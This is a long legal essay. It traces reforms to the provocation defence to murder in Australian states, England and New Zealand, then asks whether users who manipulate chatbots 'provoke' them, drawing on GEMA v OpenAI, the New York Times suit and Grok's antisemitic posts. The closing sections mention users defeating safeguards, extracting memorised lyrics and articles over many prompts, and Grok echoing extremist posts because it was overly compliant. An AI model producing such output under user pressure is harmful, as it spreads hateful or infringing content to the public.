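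The answers about a sexual advance were more mixed. In this scenario a woman, Daisy, kills a man, Vaughan, after he makes an advance at his home. Only 19.3% of respondents chose murder, while 57.9% chose manslaughter and 21.2% would have acquitted her. This is weak evidence about a case like Green's, because Daisy was a woman in every version, transgender in some, and in some versions Vaughan had pinned her against a counter and begun to undress her. Many respondents were therefore thinking about self-defence. When he had only grabbed her bottom, several said she had overreacted.

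### Who relied on the defence

Cases like Ramage's and Singh's seem to have been uncommon. In New South Wales, 232 of 897 homicide defendants raised a partial defence between 1990 and 2004, and 156 succeeded, according to an abstract from NCJRS (2006), an American criminal justice library. Those totals combine provocation, diminished responsibility (mental impairment) and excessive self-defence. A briefing for the NSW Parliament, using a Judicial Commission report on the same period, counts 11 men who successfully pleaded provocation over infidelity or the end of a relationship, which is fewer than one a year.

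Queensland's government reviewed 80 murder trials and 20 manslaughter trials from a five-year period. In a statement reproduced in Page Provan's *Queensland*, the state's Attorney-General, Kerry Shine, said the review had found that defendants very rarely relied on provocation or the separate defence of accident. He thought it showed no undue reliance on either.

English figures suggest that the typical provocation case did not involve a man killing a woman. In a sample described in the Law Commission's *Partial Defences to Murder Appendices*, 47 of the 63 victims were male, which the Commission acknowledged might surprise readers. Eleven of the 71 defendants were women, and seven of those had suffered domestic violence.

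So critics who implied that courts were constantly excusing wife-killers were exaggerating, but a low count does not show that the defence was fair. Men commit most homicides, so they would be most of the people pleading provocation under any rule. A better test of fairness is whether the rule suited men's reasons for killing better than women's. Studies cited in the same NSW Parliament briefing found that men more often kill partners out of jealousy, possessiveness or a wish for control, while women more often kill in response to a partner's violence.

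A defence that requires a loss of self-control fits a jealous rage better than prolonged fear. A woman who is smaller than her abuser may wait until he is asleep, or fetch a weapon, before attacking him. The Queensland Law Reform Commission's *Review of particular criminal defences* (2025) notes that courts may treat such planning as inconsistent with being "deprived of self-control". In 1982, partly to help abused women, New South Wales stopped requiring a sudden response, so that a jury could consider provocation that had built up over years. Judges elsewhere made similar allowances, and also accepted that fear could cause a loss of control. These changes reduced the imbalance but did not remove it, because a woman still had to present a considered decision as a loss of control.

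### Whether people can keep their tempers

The Queensland commission also thinks the defence rests on bad psychology, and agrees with the English psychiatrists that killers usually "lose control" only when they expect little resistance. Many of the Queensland respondents reached a similar conclusion about Dylan's killing of Vera. They said that strangling someone takes minutes, so he had time to stop. The same argument could be made about Ramage.

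None of this proves that a person is always fully able to stop. Someone may be able to hold back but find it much harder than usual, and the law could use the defence to recognise that difficulty. Supporters of the defence would then have to explain why anger should receive a concession that other powerful emotions do not. The Queensland Law Reform Commission points out that a person who kills out of mercy has no comparable defence. A husband who suffocates his dying wife at her request may be as distressed as one who strangles his wife for leaving, and most people would think the first much less wicked.

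The survey suggests that the public does not object to anger as such. Some respondents read that Daisy was frightened and others that she was angry, but the difference had no statistically significant effect on their verdicts. Daisy faced a man's sexual advance or assault, whereas Dylan was angry at a partner who had an affair or wanted to leave. This is roughly Victoria Nourse's distinction between anger at a legal wrong and other anger. The survey supports narrowing the defence as much as it supports abolishing it.

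### The replies from defenders

Defenders of provocation trusted juries to distinguish between killings. "Every person has got a homicide in them if the right trigger is used," a Queen's Counsel said in 2005, in a comment Echo Education collected. He thought jurors sometimes recognised this and did not want to convict of murder. The New South Wales Law Reform Commission took a similar position in 1997, when it advised against a statutory list of conduct that could not count as provocation.

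This argument has some merit. Queensland respondents without legal training drew sharp distinctions between Dylan and Daisy. But jurors with good judgment can still go wrong if they do not have all the facts. Ramage's jurors might have viewed the taunts differently if they had known how often Julie had said she was afraid. A jury may also be more lenient when asked whether an ordinary person "could" have lost control than when asked how blameworthy the defendant was.

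A second reply was that if every murderer must receive a life sentence, a partial defence may be the only way for a court to impose less on someone who deserves less. In a submission to the New South Wales inquiry, Crofts and Loughnan said that mandatory sentences had helped to sustain defences like provocation. They also said that the law sorts most killings into only two broad offences, murder and manslaughter, so courts need another way to separate very different degrees of guilt.

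By the time of Singh's trial, the sentencing argument had lost most of its force in New South Wales. The state had ended mandatory life sentences for murder in 1982, and another submission published by the NSW Parliament pointed out that judges had to consider an offender's circumstances in most murder cases. A court could have convicted Singh of murder and still given him a shorter sentence if it thought the provocation justified one. When the commission consulted the public in 2025, murder in Queensland still carried mandatory life imprisonment, with at least 20 years before parole. The public seems to dislike that rule. When Boxall and colleagues presented respondents with pairs of different murders, 72.5% disagreed that both offenders should serve the same prison term.

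The last reply is harder to answer because it concerns people the critics also wanted to protect. Some abused women who killed relied on provocation, and the New South Wales committee wanted to keep a version of the defence largely for their benefit. Self-defence would acquit such a woman completely, but it can be hard to establish if her abuser was asleep, or if he was unarmed and she used a knife. If self-defence fails and no partial defence exists, she is guilty of murder.

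Most survey respondents thought that women who kill abusive partners should be convicted of manslaughter or acquitted, according to the Queensland Law Reform Commission's summary of the survey. Even among those who wanted a murder verdict for Diana, the abused woman in one scenario, 72.3% thought there were reasons to reduce her sentence. Only 10.0% of those who would convict Dylan of murder thought there were reasons to reduce his.

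Critics replied that it would be better to improve self-defence than to keep a defence that also helped men like Ramage. Figures from Victoria, which abolished provocation in 2005, give them some support. Research cited by the Queensland Law Reform Commission found that no abused woman prosecuted in Victoria for killing her partner between 2010 and 2020 was convicted of murder. But most of these women pleaded guilty to manslaughter instead of arguing self-defence at trial, so the figures do not show that self-defence worked well for them.

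A partial defence can also harm the women it is supposed to help. In *R v Sweeney*, a Queensland woman killed her abuser during a confrontation, after a long history of violence. She pleaded guilty to manslaughter under Queensland's separate partial defence for people who kill to preserve themselves in an abusive relationship. The judge accepted that she had reasonable grounds to believe she needed force to save herself from death or serious injury. The commission thought she had a legitimate claim to self-defence, and a jury that agreed would have acquitted her.

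## How Australian states abolished or narrowed the defence

Each Australian state and territory makes its own murder law, so critics of the defence had to persuade each parliament separately. Between 2003 and 2020 Tasmania, Victoria, Western Australia and South Australia abolished provocation as a defence to murder. New South Wales, Queensland, the Australian Capital Territory (ACT) and the Northern Territory kept it in narrower forms.

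| Jurisdiction | Reform | Effect on the defence to murder |
|---|---|---|
| Tasmania | Criminal Code Amendment (Abolition of Defence of Provocation) Act 2003 | Abolished |
| Victoria | Crimes (Homicide) Act 2005 | Abolished |
| Western Australia | Criminal Law Amendment (Homicide) Act 2008 | Abolished |
| South Australia | Statutes Amendment (Abolition of Defence of Provocation and Related Matters) Act 2020 | Abolished for killings from 1 February 2021 |
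| New South Wales | Crimes Amendment (Provocation) Act 2014 | Available only if the dead person's conduct was a serious offence |
| Queensland | Criminal Code and Other Legislation Amendment Act 2011; Criminal Law Amendment Act 2017 | Defendant must prove it; words alone, a change in a relationship or a minor sexual advance count only in exceptional circumstances |
| ACT | Sexuality Discrimination Legislation Amendment Act 2004 | A non-violent sexual advance is not enough by itself |
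| Northern Territory | Criminal Reform Amendment Act (No 2) 2006 | A non-violent sexual advance is not enough by itself |

### Four states abolish the defence

Tasmania acted first. Its *Criminal Code Amendment (Abolition of Defence of Provocation) Act 2003* deleted section 160 of the state's Criminal Code, which contained the defence, without replacing it. The Act applied to every defendant whom a court had not yet asked to plead, even if the killing happened before the Act took effect.

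Tasmania's Parliament abolished the defence without a law reform commission report or a parliamentary inquiry. Abolition was probably a smaller step there than in a state with a fixed penalty for murder, because Tasmanian judges can choose the sentence. The Queensland Law Reform Commission's *Equality and integrity* (2025), a consultation paper, notes that the Tasmania Law Reform Institute relied partly on that discretion when it decided that abused people who kill do not need a separate partial defence.

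Victoria's parliament abolished the provocation defence in 2005, following a 2004 report on homicide by the state's law reform commission. The commission generally disliked partial defences and preferred to let judges account for reduced blame in sentencing. Section 3B of the *Crimes Act 1958*, available on the free legal database AustLII, abolishes the defence in a single sentence. The 2005 reforms also let courts hear evidence about the history of a violent relationship and created an offence called defensive homicide.

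Western Australia repealed the provocation defence to murder in 2008. It kept provocation as a complete defence to assault, as information sheets from the Queensland Law Reform Commission (2023) show. A jury there can still acquit a man who hits someone over a serious insult if he acts at once, responds in proportion, and neither intends nor is likely to cause death or serious injury. This reverses the old English position and is easier to defend, because the law makes allowance for a shove or a slap but not for lethal violence.

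South Australia was the last of the four states to abolish the defence. The South Australian Law Reform Institute's *‘It is a Historic Day’* (2020) records that every party supported the bill, which was based on two of the institute's reports. According to Law Handbook SA's *Provocation*, the defence remains available only for killings before 1 February 2021, so the change was not retrospective, unlike Tasmania's Act.

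South Australia abolished the defence even though it had mandatory life imprisonment for murder, which also weakens the common argument that a state with that penalty cannot do without the defence. However, the *Statutes Amendment (Abolition of Defence of Provocation and Related Matters) Act 2020* also amended the state's sentencing statute and its rules on evidence and on self-defence in cases of family violence.

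### Defensive homicide in Victoria

When Victoria abolished provocation, reformers worried about people who kill because they wrongly believe they are in danger. Suppose a woman's husband has beaten her for years. One night he comes home drunk and shouting, and she stabs him because she is convinced he is about to kill her. If she had reasonable grounds for her belief, self-defence acquits her. If the jury accepts that she was truly afraid but finds her fear unreasonable, a different rule is needed to decide her case.

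Australia's High Court developed a partial defence of excessive self-defence for people who honestly believed they were defending themselves but went further than was reasonable, then abolished it in 1987 (Naylor and Tyson, 2017, *Reforming Defences to Homicide in Victoria*). The Victorian commission wanted to restore the defence. Although it preferred to leave most questions of reduced blame to sentencing, it thought that overreacting to a threat was fundamentally different from killing under provocation, and that a jury should decide whether the defendant had overreacted.

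The Victorian Parliament created a separate offence called defensive homicide. A person who killed in the genuine but unreasonable belief that she was acting in self-defence was guilty of this offence instead of murder. In *Why Victoria should rethink the abolition of defensive homicide*, Tyson, Flynn and Ulbrick place it between murder and manslaughter in seriousness.

Parliament had created this halfway offence mainly for people who killed in response to prolonged family violence. In practice men used it most, according to The Conversation's *Victorian homicide law reforms ensure just responses to violence*, and in 2014 the Attorney-General, Robert Clark, introduced a bill to repeal it. Men's use of the offence was fairly predictable, because it covered anyone who believed they were in danger, and a man who has killed another man in a fight can easily say that he was afraid. Like a defendant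 who pleaded provocation, he could also describe the dead man's behaviour knowing that the dead man could not contradict him.

Tyson and her co-authors opposed the repeal, and the evidence on whether abused women needed the offence is mixed. In a thesis on the reforms, Farrugia analysed eight prosecutions under the 2005 law and found that no woman had succeeded with self-defence. These few cases all came before the repeal, so they show that self-defence was hard to establish but not whether the 2014 change made it easier.

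Research by Nash and Dioso-Villa, cited by the Queensland Law Reform Commission, found that a higher proportion of abused defendants go to trial in Australian jurisdictions with partial defences. A woman may be more willing to seek an acquittal at trial if the jury could convict her of a lesser offence than murder. If the only alternative to acquittal is a murder conviction, she has a strong reason to accept an offer of manslaughter. But a jury that cannot agree about self-defence may settle on the partial defence as a compromise, and convict her of manslaughter when it should have acquitted her.

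Victoria now tries to address the problem through self-defence law. A person responding to family violence may succeed in claiming self-defence even if the harm she feared was not immediate, or if she used more force than her abuser used.

### Extreme provocation in New South Wales

New South Wales kept a partial defence because the parliamentary committee that reported in 2013 wanted it to remain available to abused women. A 2014 Act renamed it "extreme provocation" and rewrote section 23 of the state's Crimes Act. A defendant who succeeds is guilty of manslaughter instead of murder.

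The jury first considers whether the killing was a response to conduct by the dead person towards or affecting the accused. That conduct must have been a serious indictable offence, which in New South Wales means one that has a maximum penalty of at least five years in prison. Greenwich (2014), in *Crimes Amendment (Provocation) Bill 2014*, a speech to the state's parliament, explained that infidelity or leaving a relationship could therefore never support the defence. Chamanjot Singh's account of what his wife had said would have failed at this point, because it is not a crime for a wife to tell her husband that she loves someone else.

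The defence would also fail for Hale, the drinker with the stammer. Mimicking him is not an offence, and knocking the glass from his hand is at most a common assault, which carries a maximum of two years. He would be guilty of murder however cruel the mockery had been. If Pryce had punched him and cut his face, the offence would probably be serious enough for the jury to consider the rest of the defence, even though the punch might have hurt Hale much less than the months of ridicule. The requirement makes the defence more predictable, but the maximum penalty for an offence is only a rough guide to how badly a particular person was wronged.

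If there was a serious offence, the jury considers whether it made the accused lose self-control, and then whether the conduct could have made an ordinary person lose control enough to intend to kill or inflict grievous bodily harm (really serious injury). Jurors must ignore the effect of drink or drugs that the accused chose to take. A delay between the offence and the killing does not rule out the defence. As under the old law, the prosecution must disprove the defence, which it can do by disproving any one of these elements.

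Section 23 also excludes conduct that was only a non-violent sexual advance to the accused. The serious offence requirement alone would not have excluded such cases, because unwanted sexual touching can itself be a serious offence in New South Wales. Without the exclusion, a man in Malcolm Green's position could argue that the dead man had committed a crime against him.

Finally, the accused cannot rely on conduct that he incited "in order to provide an excuse to use violence". If Hale wants to injure Pryce, taunts him until Pryce throws a punch and then picks up the stool, Hale has no defence. The exclusion depends on Hale's purpose. If he merely enjoys baiting people and Pryce hits him, section 23 does not bar the defence, although a jury may doubt that an ordinary person would then have picked up a stool. The English Law Commission had recommended an equally narrow exclusion in 2004.

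Critics doubted that the new test would help the women for whom the committee had kept the defence. Fitz-Gibbon, in *Kate Fitz-Gibbon responds to NSW provocation law reform*, predicted that it would be unavailable to those who killed after prolonged family violence and could not establish self-defence, and asked why the state did not abolish provocation altogether. She may have been too pessimistic about women whose partners had seriously assaulted them, since such assaults are often offences of the required kind. Her criticism is stronger for a woman whose partner controlled her mainly through humiliation and threats. To use the provocation defence, even a badly beaten woman must have lost her self-control, but she does not depend on it alone because New South Wales also has a statutory version of excessive self-defence.

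The 2014 test prevents a defendant from basing the defence on the dead person's lawful behaviour, such as leaving home. It does less to prevent false accusations. A defendant who once only had to claim that his wife insulted him must now claim that she committed a serious crime, but she is dead and cannot dispute either claim.

### Exclusions in Queensland and the territories

Queensland instead listed the kinds of conduct that would not normally count as provocation. Since 2011, section 304 of its Criminal Code has excluded words alone and anything the dead person did to end or change a domestic relationship with the defendant. This second exclusion applies even if the relationship was already over or had consisted only of dating on a number of occasions. In 2017 Parliament extended the exclusions to unwanted sexual advances that involved no touching or only minor touching, such as patting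 or pinching.

The exclusions do not apply in "circumstances of an exceptional character", and the court may consider any relevant history of violence when deciding whether such circumstances exist, so the defence remains available to some abused people. The 2011 amendments also made Queensland the only Australian jurisdiction in which the defendant must prove provocation, on the balance of probabilities. A Queensland jury that only suspects a defendant may be telling the truth must therefore reject the defence, whereas the jurors in Singh's trial in New South Wales had to give him the benefit of a reasonable doubt.

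The Queensland Law Reform Commission, which had recommended limits of this kind in 2008, concluded in its consultation paper that the amendments "have not worked as intended". It reported that a government taskforce on women's safety believed the High Court's interpretation of the 2011 changes had defeated their purpose. Because section 304 excludes provocation "based on" the end of a relationship, a man whose wife is leaving him has an incentive to say that he lost control over something else, such as a slap during the argument. The amendments also made the jury's task harder, since a judge may need to explain what an ordinary person could have done, then the exclusion, and then what might make a case exceptional.

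The ACT and the Northern Territory changed less. In both, a non-violent sexual advance is not enough on its own for the defence, though a jury can consider it along with other conduct. During the ACT's debate in 2004, Stefaniak, a member, said the territory would be the first to enact such a rule, according to the ACT Legislative Assembly. Both territories still expressly allow a defence based on "grossly insulting words or gestures". Under the Northern Territory's code, the killing also need not have been sudden or in reasonable proportion to the provocation. A man who says his wife taunted him about a lover can therefore still put the defence to a jury there, if the judge thinks there is enough evidence.

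### The Queensland proposals

In 2017, Queensland's Parliament added the exclusion for sexual advances and left the rest of the provocation defence in place. Some websites nevertheless say that the state has already abolished the defence entirely. Lawrie's *Did You Know?*, for example, lists Queensland with Victoria and Western Australia as having done so, and dates Queensland's change to 2017.

The confusion may grow, because the Queensland Law Reform Commission recommended abolishing the defence in its final report, delivered on 1 December 2025. The report has 428 pages and 36 recommendations, according to Proctor's *Queensland Law Reform Commission proposes major changes to criminal defences*. The Attorney-General, Deb Frecklington, tabled it in Parliament in April 2026 and would consider the recommendations before the government implemented any, according to InDaily Qld's *Murder, or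 self-defence?* (2026).

The Queensland Law Reform Commission proposes repealing three defences. The first is killing on provocation. The second is provocation to assault, which is a complete defence, as it is in Western Australia. The third covers people who use reasonable force to stop someone repeating an insult. In place of these defences, courts would have to consider provocation by the victim when they sentence an offender.

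For murder, that rule would have little effect under the state's present penalties. A murderer must serve at least 20 years before parole, or 25 if the victim was a police officer and 30 if the offender committed more than one murder, and a judge cannot shorten these periods because of provocation. The commission therefore recommends keeping the mandatory life sentence but turning the minimums into standard periods for a case of middling seriousness, which a judge could raise or lower. It warns that some of its recommendations depend on each other and that Parliament should not enact them in isolation. If Parliament repealed the defence but left the minimums alone, a killer who now receives a fixed term for manslaughter would serve at least 20 years, however grave the provocation.

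The Queensland commission also proposes a partial defence for a person in an abusive relationship who genuinely believes she needs to defend herself but responds unreasonably. This resembles Victoria's defensive homicide but would be confined to abusive domestic relationships, so two men who fight outside a pub could not use it. The commission considered a defence based on the trauma of domestic violence, which would not have required a belief that force was necessary, but chose one that a jury could treat as an extension of self-defence.

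Parliament does not seem to have acted on any of this. In May 2026 Shannon Fentiman, a member of the Queensland Parliament, asked Frecklington when the government would respond and whether it would implement the provocation reforms. Frecklington's written answer gave no date (Queensland Parliament, *Question on Notice No. 527*, 2026). She wrote that no law required a formal response, and that the government would adopt recommendations that supported victims and made the state safer. She did not say whether repealing section 304 was one of them. No repeal bill seems to have followed, so Queensland defendants can apparently still plead provocation to a murder charge.

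### From guilt to sentence

In the states that abolished the defence, provocation no longer affects whether a killer is guilty of murder, but a judge can still consider it in sentencing, to the extent that the penalty for murder allows discretion. The Victorian commission intended this in 2004, and Queensland's commission now proposes to require judges to consider it. A similar choice arises with AI companies, because a court could consider a user's manipulation when deciding whether a company is liable or only when setting the amount it must pay.

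New Zealand's Parliament also repealed the defence in 2009, by 116 votes to five, after two Law Commission reports had recommended repeal, according to RNZ's *MPs repeal provocation defence in homicide cases* (2009). In *Provocation bill gets unanimous support*, the Justice Minister, Power (2009), said that the defence "rewards a lack of self-control". In a speech published by Scoop, one member wanted judges to consider an offender's cultural background when assessing how offensive the provocation had been. However, because the bill dealt only with repeal, parliamentary rules prevented members from using it to amend the Sentencing Act.

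England also abolished its old defence in 2009, but the Coroners and Justice Act replaced it with a partial defence of "loss of control", which is still considered when deciding guilt. The killer must have feared serious violence from the victim, reacted to something of an "extremely grave character" that gave a justifiable sense of being seriously wronged, or both. The loss of control need not be sudden, but the defence fails if the killer acted in a considered desire for revenge, and the jury must disregard the fact that something said or done amounted to sexual infidelity. In New South Wales, whether the dead person's conduct was serious enough depends on the maximum penalty for it. English jurors have to make that moral judgment themselves, so Hale might succeed in England if they thought that months of mockery were grave enough.

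The Victorian commission's approach moves provocation from the trial to sentencing. A killer can still blame the victim in front of the judge, but the conviction is for murder whatever the victim said or did. This addresses critics' objection to calling such killings manslaughter.

Moving the question of provocation from a jury to a sentencing judge may also make false accusations against the victim less useful. An Australian offender who relies on a disputed fact in mitigation generally has to prove it on the balance of probabilities, whereas in most jurisdictions the prosecution must disprove provocation beyond reasonable doubt at a murder trial. Unlike a jury, the judge usually gives reasons, so the victim's family can see which parts of the story the court accepted, and the prosecution can appeal if the sentence is far too low. But reasons can also do harm, because if a judge says that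 a dead woman provoked her husband and reduces his sentence by years as a result, the criticism of her carries more authority than it did when his lawyer made it.

Repealing section 304 would remove Queensland's exclusions for words, separation and sexual advances, and the recommendation on sentencing contains no list to replace them. The court would have to consider provocation but would not have to reduce the sentence. If a man killed in anger because his wife was leaving, one judge might treat the anger only as an explanation of his motive and give him no credit for it, while another might think it deserved some sympathy. Parliament could reduce the risk of such sympathy by borrowing the English requirement of a justifiable sense of being seriously wronged, since a woman who leaves her husband has not wronged him in any way the law should recognise.

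The commission also wants police and prosecutors to consider how far an incident resulted from provocation when they decide whether a charge is in the public interest. This makes sense for minor assaults, because repealing the complete defence would otherwise expose people to conviction for a single shove after a serious insult. Prosecutors are very unlikely to drop a murder charge on this ground. In an assault case, however, the decision may rest on the accused's account of what the victim said, and a court may never hear the victim's response.

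## Is adversarial prompting a kind of provocation?

A killer who pleaded provocation had to show that the person he killed had behaved badly, that he had lost his self-control, usually at once, and that an ordinary person in his place could have done the same. An AI company that blames a user for a chatbot's output makes a similar accusation, but nobody has asked it to meet those conditions, and it would have trouble with nearly all of them.

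### Loss of self-control

Suppose a user spends an hour talking a chatbot into writing a defamatory article about a neighbour, and the neighbour sues the company that developed the chatbot. The company's engineers took no part in the conversation, and none of them lost self-control.

The company might compare the model to an employee, since employers occasionally escape liability when an employee loses her temper. In *Deatons v Flew* (1949), an Australian barmaid threw a glass in a customer's face and he lost the sight of an eye. The High Court held that her employer was not liable, because she had acted out of personal resentment and not as part of her job. The comparison works against the company, because a chatbot's only job is to answer prompts, and the model was doing that when it wrote the article.

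It is also hard to say what self-control the model could have lost. A chatbot produces a manipulated answer in the same way as a refusal, by calculating which words are likely to come next. We could loosely describe its trained tendency to refuse as self-control. But when a refusal fails, the calculation has come out differently, and nothing in it corresponds to the inner struggle for which the law made allowances in an angry man.

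Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes Grok, came closest to a plea of lost self-control. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages on X and praised Hitler. Musk said that Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts and too eager to please, which had left it open to manipulation, and that the company was dealing with the problem.

Musk blamed users for provoking Grok, as a defendant pleading provocation would. But he was describing how Grok tended to respond to everyone, and the provocation defence did not excuse a killer for having a bad temper. A chatbot's tendency to comply is an even worse excuse because the developer can change it, as Musk implied when he promised a fix. A few days later, xAI traced the episode to an update to the code around the model. It said the update had made Grok prone to echoing users' posts, including extremist ones, for about 16 hours. So users did influence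 what Grok wrote, but the company's own update had enabled them to do so.

### Suddenness and the ordinary person

Suddenness mattered in the old law of provocation because it suggested that the killer had had no time to think. A developer has plenty of time to think, even though its chatbot replies within seconds and the reply may look sudden. The developer decides what to train the model on, which requests it should refuse and when to release it, and makes most of these decisions months before the conversation that leads to a lawsuit.

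Timing might help the developer in one situation. If a user copies a new way of getting round safeguards within hours of its publication, even a careful developer may not have had time to respond. That excuse is much weaker a month later. But this argument is about how fast a developer can reasonably repair a fault, and it would be just as strong if the user had found the fault by accident.

The ordinary-person test needs a substitute for the ordinary person. One possible substitute is an ordinary model: a court could ask whether it would have produced the harmful output when given the same prompts. Lawyers could test this by entering the prompts into several rival chatbots. The results would be useful evidence, because if the others all refused, a better safeguard was probably available. As a legal standard, though, this comparison would let the industry set its own level of care. If every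 chatbot on the market produced the harmful output, every developer would have a defence, even if better safeguards would have cost them little.

The other possible standard is the reasonable developer. A court would then ask what precautions a careful company would have taken, and the user's conduct would matter only so far as such a company would have prepared for it. This is the better question, but courts already ask it in ordinary negligence cases, so they would not need the provocation defence.

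It also matters who did the provoking. In the example of the defamatory article, the neighbour did nothing to the chatbot or the company, and the Law Commission saw almost no room for a defence when a killer had deliberately attacked someone other than the provoker. When the user is also the injured person, as Starbuck may be, the user may still have done nothing wrong. Asking a chatbot a question about yourself is legal, and until 1957 lawful conduct could not count as provocation.

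### *GEMA v OpenAI*

A German court has considered OpenAI's argument that the claimant provoked ChatGPT's output. GEMA, which collects licence fees for songwriters and music publishers, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine German songs, all of which OpenAI had used to train its models. GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT for the lyrics of each song by title, and followed up with requests such as "please give me the first verse too". ChatGPT did not search the web, but its answers contained recognisable parts of every song, mixed in places with invented lines.

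According to LG München I's judgment *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), OpenAI said that GEMA had provoked these answers. It complained that GEMA's lawyers had tried their prompts several times and had set up some of the chatbots as "experts in song lyrics" to push the model off its "neutral path". OpenAI also argued that only the user makes the copy, because the user's prompt largely determines the content and starts the process.

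OpenAI gave the court its own example to show that a user could provoke such an output. It had set the chatbot a riddle of 13 questions with one-word answers and told it to join the answers into a sentence. The answers included another word for "without breath", the product of six times six, and the surname of Manuel, Germany's goalkeeper when it won the 2014 World Cup (Neuer, which also means "new"). The resulting sentence contained lines from two of the songs.

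The court accepted that users can provoke outputs, but thought the riddle supported GEMA's case. The riddle's questions already contained the lyrics, so a person who had never heard either song could have solved it. GEMA's lawyers, by contrast, had typed little more than a title, so the lyrics must have come from the model. The court found it implausible that such simple prompts had provoked the output, and ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were too long and complex.

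On 11 November 2025 the court ruled largely for GEMA. It ordered OpenAI to stop storing the lyrics in its models and reproducing them in answers, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. OpenAI must also disclose what it earned from these uses and pay damages, which the court can calculate only after that disclosure. GEMA lost only its claim that ChatGPT had violated the songwriters' personality rights by attributing garbled lyrics to them, as Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) notes. An OpenAI spokesperson told Euronews (2025) that the decision concerned "a limited set of lyrics" and did not affect the millions of Germans who use its technology.

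The remark about provocation comes in paragraphs 275 to 277, where the court decides who made the copies that appeared in the answers. German courts settle this with principles from criminal law, under which the person with *Tatherrschaft*, or control over the act, commits the offence and others may be liable as helpers. The court held that OpenAI had control because it ran the models, had chosen the lyrics as training data and was responsible for the models' design. OpenAI had not lost that control to the user, "as could be the case" if a user provokes the output. A user does not become the one who makes the copy merely by triggering it with a prompt.

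### What the Munich remark leaves open

The court decided very little with this remark. It had already found that GEMA provoked nothing, so it did not need to say what would follow if a user had. It wrote only that control "could" pass to the user. The headnote above the judgment may give a stronger impression, because it says that control "can" be lost in this way, but an editor wrote it, not the judges.

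The court also did not define a provoked output. OpenAI's riddle is presumably one, but an extreme example, because the person asking supplied all the content. A user might instead supply no content and keep prompting until the model stops refusing. ChatGPT did not refuse GEMA's lawyers, so the judges had no reason to consider whether overcoming a safeguard would also transfer control to the user.

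The Munich court seems to have used "provoke" in its everyday sense of "bring about", and was not applying anything like the provocation defence. Section 213 of the German Criminal Code lowers the sentence of a killer whose victim moved him to anger by ill-treatment or a grave insult, but the court's discussion of control does not refer to it. The effect would also be different, because provocation makes a killer guilty of something less serious, whereas a company that loses control of the act has not made the copy at all, although it could still be liable as a helper if it had the necessary intent.

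Much of the judgment would stand even if GEMA's lawyers had provoked the answers. The court held that OpenAI had infringed copyright twice, first by storing the lyrics in the model and again by reproducing them in answers. The first infringement was complete before the lawyers entered any prompts. If they had used only riddles, they might have failed to prove that the model contained the lyrics, but their prompts would not have caused it to store them.

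The ruling is not final. The official Bavarian database lists an appeal to the Higher Regional Court of Munich, and Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) described the case as still under appeal in August 2026. The court does not seem to have ruled since.

In July 2026 the same chamber of the Munich court ruled against Suno, a company whose AI model generates music. GEMA had entered the original lyrics, the title and a musical style, and complained that Suno's tracks copied the melodies and arrangements, which it had not entered. GEMA needed between four and 176 prompts per song. SKW Schwarz's *KI-Flash* (2026) reports that the court again held the company responsible and not the user, because such open prompts did not control the specific content. But the court rejected GEMA's argument that Suno had made the works available to the public, which requires that people can get a work at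 a time they choose. It was not satisfied that they could if it took up to 176 identical requests. GEMA won on a broader right of public communication instead.

The European Union's Court of Justice may soon provide a different test. A Hungarian publisher, Like Company, is suing Google, alleging that its Gemini chatbot reproduced news articles. The Hungarian court asked whether the provider makes the copy when a user's instruction matches or refers to the text of an article, according to the question published by the Dutch legal site IE-Forum. An adviser to the Court, Szpunar (2026), proposed an answer on 3 November 2026 in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*. According to a summary in the Ukrainian legal newspaper Закон і Бізнес, *Чатботи зі штучним інтелектом можуть порушувати права видавців преси* (2026), he would hold the provider responsible if such use is part of its business model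 or if it failed to take suitable measures to prevent it. His opinion does not bind the judges, who have yet to rule.

The two approaches could give different results when a user works hard to defeat a safeguard. The Munich court asks who determined the content, and even a persistent user may not have determined any of it. Szpunar asks what the company did to prevent the copying, so a company with good safeguards might escape responsibility even though all the words came from its model. His approach seems fairer to a careful developer, but it doesn't reduce the developer's responsibility just because the user behaved badly.

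### The *New York Times* and entrapment

OpenAI had made a similar complaint in the United States. The *New York Times* sued it for copyright infringement in December 2023 and attached examples of ChatGPT reproducing long passages from its articles. OpenAI replied that the newspaper had manipulated its prompts, often by pasting in long excerpts, to make the model repeat the rest. In a later court filing it accused the *Times* of paying someone to hack its products and said the examples had taken tens of thousands of attempts. The newspaper's lawyers answered that they had used the product only to look for evidence of copying.

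Like GEMA, the *Times* was both the alleged manipulator and the alleged victim. But it was investigating, and wanted the output as evidence of something it believed OpenAI had already done. Suppose an investigator pastes in the first three paragraphs of an article and the model supplies the next four word for word. The prompt is a strong hint, but it does not contain those four paragraphs. If they are long and distinctive, they are good evidence that the model retained the article from its training.

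OpenAI's complaint has more force on the question of how much harm the outputs did, even if it does not help OpenAI on whether it copied the articles. If it takes thousands of attempts to extract an article, few ordinary readers will ever get one that way, and the newspaper has probably lost few subscribers as a result. The Munich court drew much the same distinction in Suno's case, where 176 prompts could prove that a song was in the model but not that the public had ready access to it.

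Entrapment suits this complaint better than provocation because it doesn't require a loss of self-control. In American federal law, defendants have a defence if government agents induced them to commit a crime they were not already disposed to commit. English courts don't treat entrapment as a defence, but they can halt the prosecution. Since *Looseley* (2001), they have asked mainly whether the police did more than offer an ordinary opportunity to break the law. An undercover officer who asks a dealer for drugs at the usual price offers an ordinary opportunity. By analogy, a lawyer who asks a chatbot for a song's lyrics does the same.

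However, these rules exist because the state should not create the crimes it punishes. A newspaper suing over its own articles is not the state and is not trying to punish anyone. A company would have a better complaint if a regulator's own testers extracted a harmful answer by elaborate manipulation and the regulator then fined the company for that answer alone. Even then, the regulator could reply that it was fining the company for the weak safeguard, which existed before the test.

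### Human frailty and imperfect safeguards

Nineteenth-century judges called the provocation defence a concession to human frailty, but a chatbot's harmful output does not come from its developer's staff losing their tempers. If any human weakness contributes to a bad safeguard, it is more likely to be impatience to release a product before a competitor does. The Law Commission thought righteous anger a better excuse than greed, so a company that saved money on testing would have the weaker excuse.

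Victoria Nourse's theory, under which the defence depends on whether the killer's anger was justified, does not help either. A developer might be justifiably annoyed with a user who breaks its terms of service, but that annoyance is not why it built the safeguard badly.

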